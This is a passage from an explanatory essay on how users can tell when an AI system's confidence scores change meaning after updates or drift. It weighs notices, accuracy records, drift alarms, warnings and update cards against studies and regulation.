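The value of a notice also depends on what share of updates matter. Suppose one update in five cuts the accuracy of answers scored at 90% to 70%. Without a notice, the bookkeeper gives a 1% chance that this has happened recently. To become 90% sure of it, she needs evidence that favours a change by 891 to 1, which takes about 44 outcomes on average. With a notice, she starts at 20% and needs only 36 to 1, or about 23 outcomes. If one update in a hundred did this much damage, the notice would leave her at 1% and she would still need about 44 outcomes. A company that announces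 every minor change therefore makes its notices less informative, even to users who keep reading them.

People may also assume from a notice that the change is an improvement, as participants in the picture-naming experiment by Pareek and colleagues seem to have done. Knowing that changes were possible did help people in the ring-drawing experiments, but the instructions there gave them no reason to expect an improvement.

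### A record of recent accuracy

A more direct signal is a running record of how often answers at each score have been right. Suppose the bookkeeper's screen shows this line:

*Answers scored 90% were right 28 of the last 40 times.*

A program can produce it from the scores and outcomes alone. The best estimate of the accuracy is 28/40, or 70%, but with so few outcomes luck still matters, so the display should include a range. One standard choice is the Wilson interval:

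[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of outcomes, and *z* is 1.96 for a range that contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For 28 out of 40, the range runs from 55% to 82%.

If the accuracy were still 90%, a record this bad would turn up about once in 2,600 tries, so her old reading is almost certainly wrong. If it were 80%, her break-even point, it would turn up about once in 11 tries. That leaves some doubt about whether she is losing money, but she should stop accepting these answers anyway, because her best estimate is a loss of 2 cents per answer, with a range from a gain of 0.4 cents to a loss of 5.

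The next table shows how the range narrows as the record grows, assuming 70% of the answers are right and she learns ten outcomes a week.

| Display | Range | Weeks of outcomes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of the last 20 | 48% to 85% | 2 |
| 28 of the last 40 | 55% to 82% | 4 |
| 140 of the last 200 | 63% to 76% | 20 |

A longer record is also slower to reflect a change. If accuracy drops from 90% to 70% overnight, the 40-answer display will show an average of 32 right answers after two weeks, because half of the answers it counts are from before the drop. That is her break-even point, although she has been losing 2 cents per answer since the drop. Developers can avoid this lag after an update by restarting the count, but after a change of population they may not know when to restart it.

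The record will mislead her if the outcomes in it aren't typical. Suppose the system scores 160 receipts at 90% and gets 144 of them right, as it should. Clients query 12 of the 16 wrong answers and 28 of the right ones, and only the queried receipts enter the record. The display will again show 28 correct out of 40.

It can also raise false suspicions if it covers many scores. With ten score levels and no change at any of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten ranges will miss the true accuracy.

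Finally, a record can be too general. A single figure for answers scored at 90% would hide the difference between shop and restaurant receipts. Developers can calculate a separate figure for each type of case, though collecting enough outcomes for each type takes longer. In the experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), for example, participants learned that an AI was 90% accurate overall and, on ten of thirty cases, also saw its much lower accuracy on that type of case.

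### What people do when they learn that scores are miscalibrated

People who know that an AI's scores are wrong don't necessarily make better decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 252 people in two experiments to identify which of three US cities a photo showed. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

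In both experiments, participants began with ten practice photos. In one experiment, they practised without help. In the other, the researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, gave them feedback after each photo, and showed them at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. All participants then worked through thirty more photos without feedback.

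| | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, help | Underconfident AI, no help | Underconfident AI, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who recognised the miscalibration | 26% | 74% | 29% | 76% |
| Average rating of trust in the AI's answers | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Advice adopted | 70% | 46% | 40% | 45% |
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 41% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting right advice) | 73% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
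| Accuracy gained by using the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, help made people follow less of its advice, both right and wrong, without clearly improving their ability to tell the two apart. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. More strangely, people learned that the underconfident AI's answers were better than its scores indicated, yet they trusted those answers less and didn't follow them significantly more often. A company that tells users it has been understating its system's confidence might get the same reaction.

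The researchers' wording may be partly to blame. Their example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The AI in the experiment was overconfident by 10 points on average, so anyone who took the example literally would have discounted that AI's scores too much. A record of its accuracy at each score would at least have shown people how much to correct.

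Participants also had little to gain from the AI, because they were right about 65% of the time without it, almost as often as the AI was. The help combined a statement with feedback, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The scores kept the same meaning throughout, so no participant had months of experience to unlearn.

### Alarms from drift monitoring

Developers can have a program check for changes and alert users when it finds one, so that users don't have to study a record. Programs that compare new inputs or scores with old ones can raise an alarm as soon as the restaurant receipts arrive, even if accuracy hasn't changed. They would also miss a new tax rule. Programs that check outcomes, for example with the CUSUM rule, can detect a fall in accuracy, but only after enough outcomes have come in.

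If harmful changes are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose accuracy falls harmfully in 2% of months, and a program raises an alarm in 90% of those months and 10% of the others. Over a thousand months, it would raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 16% of its alarms would be true. If developers could cut false alarms to 1% of the other months without missing more changes, 65% would be true.

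Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of a false alarm. After an alarm, the bookkeeper could categorize by hand the next 40 receipts scored at 90% and compare her categories with the system's. This would give her a full record in one week instead of four. If the alarm is false, she loses 2 cents per receipt, or 80 cents in total. If it is true, she avoids losing about $3.20 while the ordinary record fills up. Checking saves money on average if more than one alarm in five is true, so she should check when alarms are right 65% of the time and ignore them when they are right 16% of the time.

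An alarm should also show whether accuracy rose or fell. A program that detects any change in accuracy will respond to an improvement as well as a decline. Users who learn only that accuracy has changed may become more cautious just when the 90% answers have become more reliable.

Someone also has to decide which alarms to pass on to users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that engineers have good tools for tracking how deployed models change, but these tools don't by themselves identify the changes that matter to users.

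### Warnings about unusual cases and about AI error

A program can also flag a single case, such as a receipt with an amount far outside the range in the training data. It can do this before anyone knows whether the AI's answer was correct. The user learns that the score on this receipt may be less reliable than usual, though not by how much. No flag will appear if the cases look normal, even if the meaning of the score has changed. And if most of the new cases are unusual, users may see so many flags that they stop paying attention to them.

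DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, people would make larger adjustments on outliers, meaning cases unlike the training data, than on ordinary cases. Participants who saw a mixture of the two adjusted them by amounts that were too similar. Their final predictions were 143 to 176% further from the best possible predictions than those of participants who saw only outliers or only ordinary cases.

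In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced this error by 35% on average. An endorsement, a message that a case is within the normal range, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. This is good evidence of better discrimination, because people became better at varying their adjustments from case to case. But if these participants started out as far off as those in the first experiment, the two messages together would still have left them 24 to 41% further from the best predictions than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also worked with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

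Endorsements could mislead users after an unannounced update. The bookkeeper's shop receipts would still look normal, so the program would keep endorsing them, even if the answers that the new model gave with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

General reminders that AI makes mistakes are easier to provide than flags, but they don't identify which answers to doubt. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such reminders in three experiments with a made-up medical task. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells, which most of them could do well alone. An AI recommended the right answer for 50 of 60 samples and the wrong answer for the other ten, which all had the same 60:40 mix of colours.

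In the first experiment, some participants learned beforehand that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, others learned that 20% were wrong, and the rest got no figure. The other two experiments compared people who read a general warning about AI errors and biases with people who didn't. The last column below covers samples with the opposite 60:40 mix, on which the AI was right.

| Experiment | Message | Mistakes where the AI was wrong | Mistakes where the AI was right |
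|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, people who were warned followed bad advice less often and did about as well as before where the advice was good. In the third experiment, however, the general warning made no significant difference while people were using the AI. People who worked without any AI made mistakes on only 4% of the samples that it got wrong. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing errors rather than accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could have been due to chance. The evidence is better for giving people an error figure than for giving them none.

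Participants could resist bad advice because they could see the right answer in the picture. A warning might similarly help the bookkeeper if it made her open more receipts, but it wouldn't help a user who can't judge the answer even after looking.

Knowing the AI's average error rate was not enough to keep users from following bad advice. In the first experiment, the group that got no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. That was closer to the true rate of 17% than either other group's estimate, yet this group followed the most bad advice. Its members didn't apply what they knew about the error rate to the samples on which the AI was always wrong.

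### Explaining how the versions differ

Suppose a doctor enters the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Hatherley calls this update opacity if even an expert can't work out why the two versions give different answers. The doctor can't tell whether the update fixed a mistake or introduced one, and she may defer to the new version just because it is newer. Hatherley also expects update opacity to slow relearning.

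Ferrario and Hatherley describe three reasons users may not learn what an update changed. The developers may have kept no usable record of the changes. The record may exist but be buried in technical documents. Or users may have the record but be unable to use it, like a doctor in an emergency who has no time to read it.

One remedy is a program that explains why the old model gave one diagnosis and the new model another. Hatherley objects that such programs only approximate a model's reasoning. They can give a plausible but wrong explanation of a change, which might make users overconfident. The explanations would also give busy people more to read.

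Developers could issue an update card after each release, listing changes in performance, training data, limitations and biases. Hatherley doubts that anyone could maintain these cards for a system that changes every other day, and notes that developers often neglect their existing documentation. He also objects that a card describes the model in general and doesn't explain why its answer changed in a particular case.

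That last objection matters less for confidence scores. To read a score correctly, the bookkeeper needs to know the new accuracy at each score, which is a general fact about the model. She doesn't need to know why one receipt moved to a new category. After the repair described earlier, developers could state on a card that answers scored at 90% used to be right 70% of the time and are now right 90% of the time. They can measure this before release. If the accuracy is about 90%, about 380 test answers at that score would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. But the figure would describe the developers' test cases and could be wrong for the bookkeeper's clients.

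A third remedy is to keep updates compatible. Besides the loss in performance, Hatherley objects that developers can't measure compatibility without knowing the right answers. For sepsis, for example, doctors have no universally agreed definition or test. Even full compatibility wouldn't keep the meaning of a score fixed.

Because none of these remedies fully satisfies him, Hatherley suggests that interpretable models, which are simple enough for users to follow how they produce their outputs, may often be the best choice when the stakes are high. Critics reply that simpler models are less accurate, though researchers dispute how often that is true. Interpretable models can also lose calibration. Regression models are among the easier kinds to interpret, but those that predicted kidney injury at Veterans Affairs hospitals drifted more than the neural network.

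Hatherley also considers the objection that worrying about update opacity applies a double standard to AI, since human experts change their minds without telling colleagues and medical guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never learn. He replies that these unexplained changes cause trouble too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and unclear changes to advice on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful. But he thinks AI deserves more concern, because a human expert can answer questions about a change of mind and is less likely to change dramatically after a minor update. An AI system can also affect millions of decisions at once, and its users are prone to accept its output without looking further.

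The reply is strongest where users can't question the system. Users can ask a language model why its advice differs from its predecessor's, but a fluent answer may be no more faithful than the explanations Hatherley warns about. The comparison with people suggests a more modest standard for confidence scores. If a colleague's "90% sure" came to mean something different, we would want to know how often she is now right when she says it, even if she couldn't explain the change.

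Experiments suggest that explanations can change how people feel about an update without changing what they do. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. An AI gave a prediction for each case and named the two features that mattered most. After 15 of the 30 cases, the researchers told everyone that the model was being updated. From then on, all groups in an experiment saw the same predictions, but some saw explanations similar to the old ones and others saw very different ones. The researchers never told participants which predictions were right.

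The changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people adopted the AI's predictions in either task. They also had no reliable effect on stated trust in the mushroom task, where most people knew too little to judge the explanations. In the loan task, stated trust rose when the explanations shifted from features that seemed irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income. It fell when they shifted the other way. The predictions were the same in both cases, so people were responding to how plausible the explanations seemed. The explanations also couldn't have made people much better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, since people followed the AI about as often as before.

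Wang and Yin also found that, among participants who had understood the old model, those who perceived a bigger change in the explanations tended to think accuracy had improved more. The researchers suspect that people expect updates to improve a product. Since all the participants knew about the update, the experiment doesn't show the effect of the notice itself.

Showing people what each version does may work better than describing it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an AI agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, a new version became available, and it could be better or worse than the old one. One group only received a notice. The others chose which version to keep after watching both side by side on the board they had just used, a random board, or the board where the versions'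 scores differed most.

The board with the largest difference made people significantly better at recognising whether an update had helped or harmed. It also reduced their tendency to assume that their corrections had improved the agent. These results concern how well people judged versions of the agent, not single answers. The people who only received a notice couldn't choose between versions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would have chosen.

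The agent gave no confidence scores, but developers could borrow the idea by showing the bookkeeper the receipts on which the old and new versions differ most, with the correct category for each. She would quickly see what kind of mistake was new. To learn how common it was, she would still need the accuracy at each score, because examples chosen for their contrast aren't typical.

### What rules and release notes require

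The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, whose purpose affects people's safety or rights. A hospital's diagnostic model is more likely to qualify than the bookkeeper's receipt sorter. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe the Act, developers must provide instructions for use, meet expected levels of accuracy and monitor the system after release. A change that developers didn't foresee in the original assessment requires a new one if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Many other changes, including retraining and recalibration, don't require a new assessment, even if they affect how users should read the output.

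The recalibration of the bookkeeper's system changed none of its answers, so users couldn't detect such a change from an overall accuracy figure in the instructions. The Act also requires people to supervise AI in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI plan changes in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", a maker sets out which changes to expect and how it will carry them out safely, and then monitors the product in use. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe them, neither regime specifically requires developers to tell users that a score's calibration has changed.

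Companies' release notes don't tell users that a confidence score has changed meaning. Hu and colleagues found that major releases since GPT-4 lacked calibration tests, so companies had no calibration figures to put in their notes.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue against announcing every change because the number of notices would overwhelm users. They propose that developers track all changes but tell each group of users only about those large enough to affect how that group should rely on the system. For confidence scores, this threshold is hard to set because it depends on how accurate each user needs the answers to be. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% makes no difference to the bookkeeper's decisions, but someone who needs 87% should stop accepting the answers. A developer who doesn't know what accuracy users need could publish the accuracy at each score after every update and let users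 choose the level at which they want an alert.
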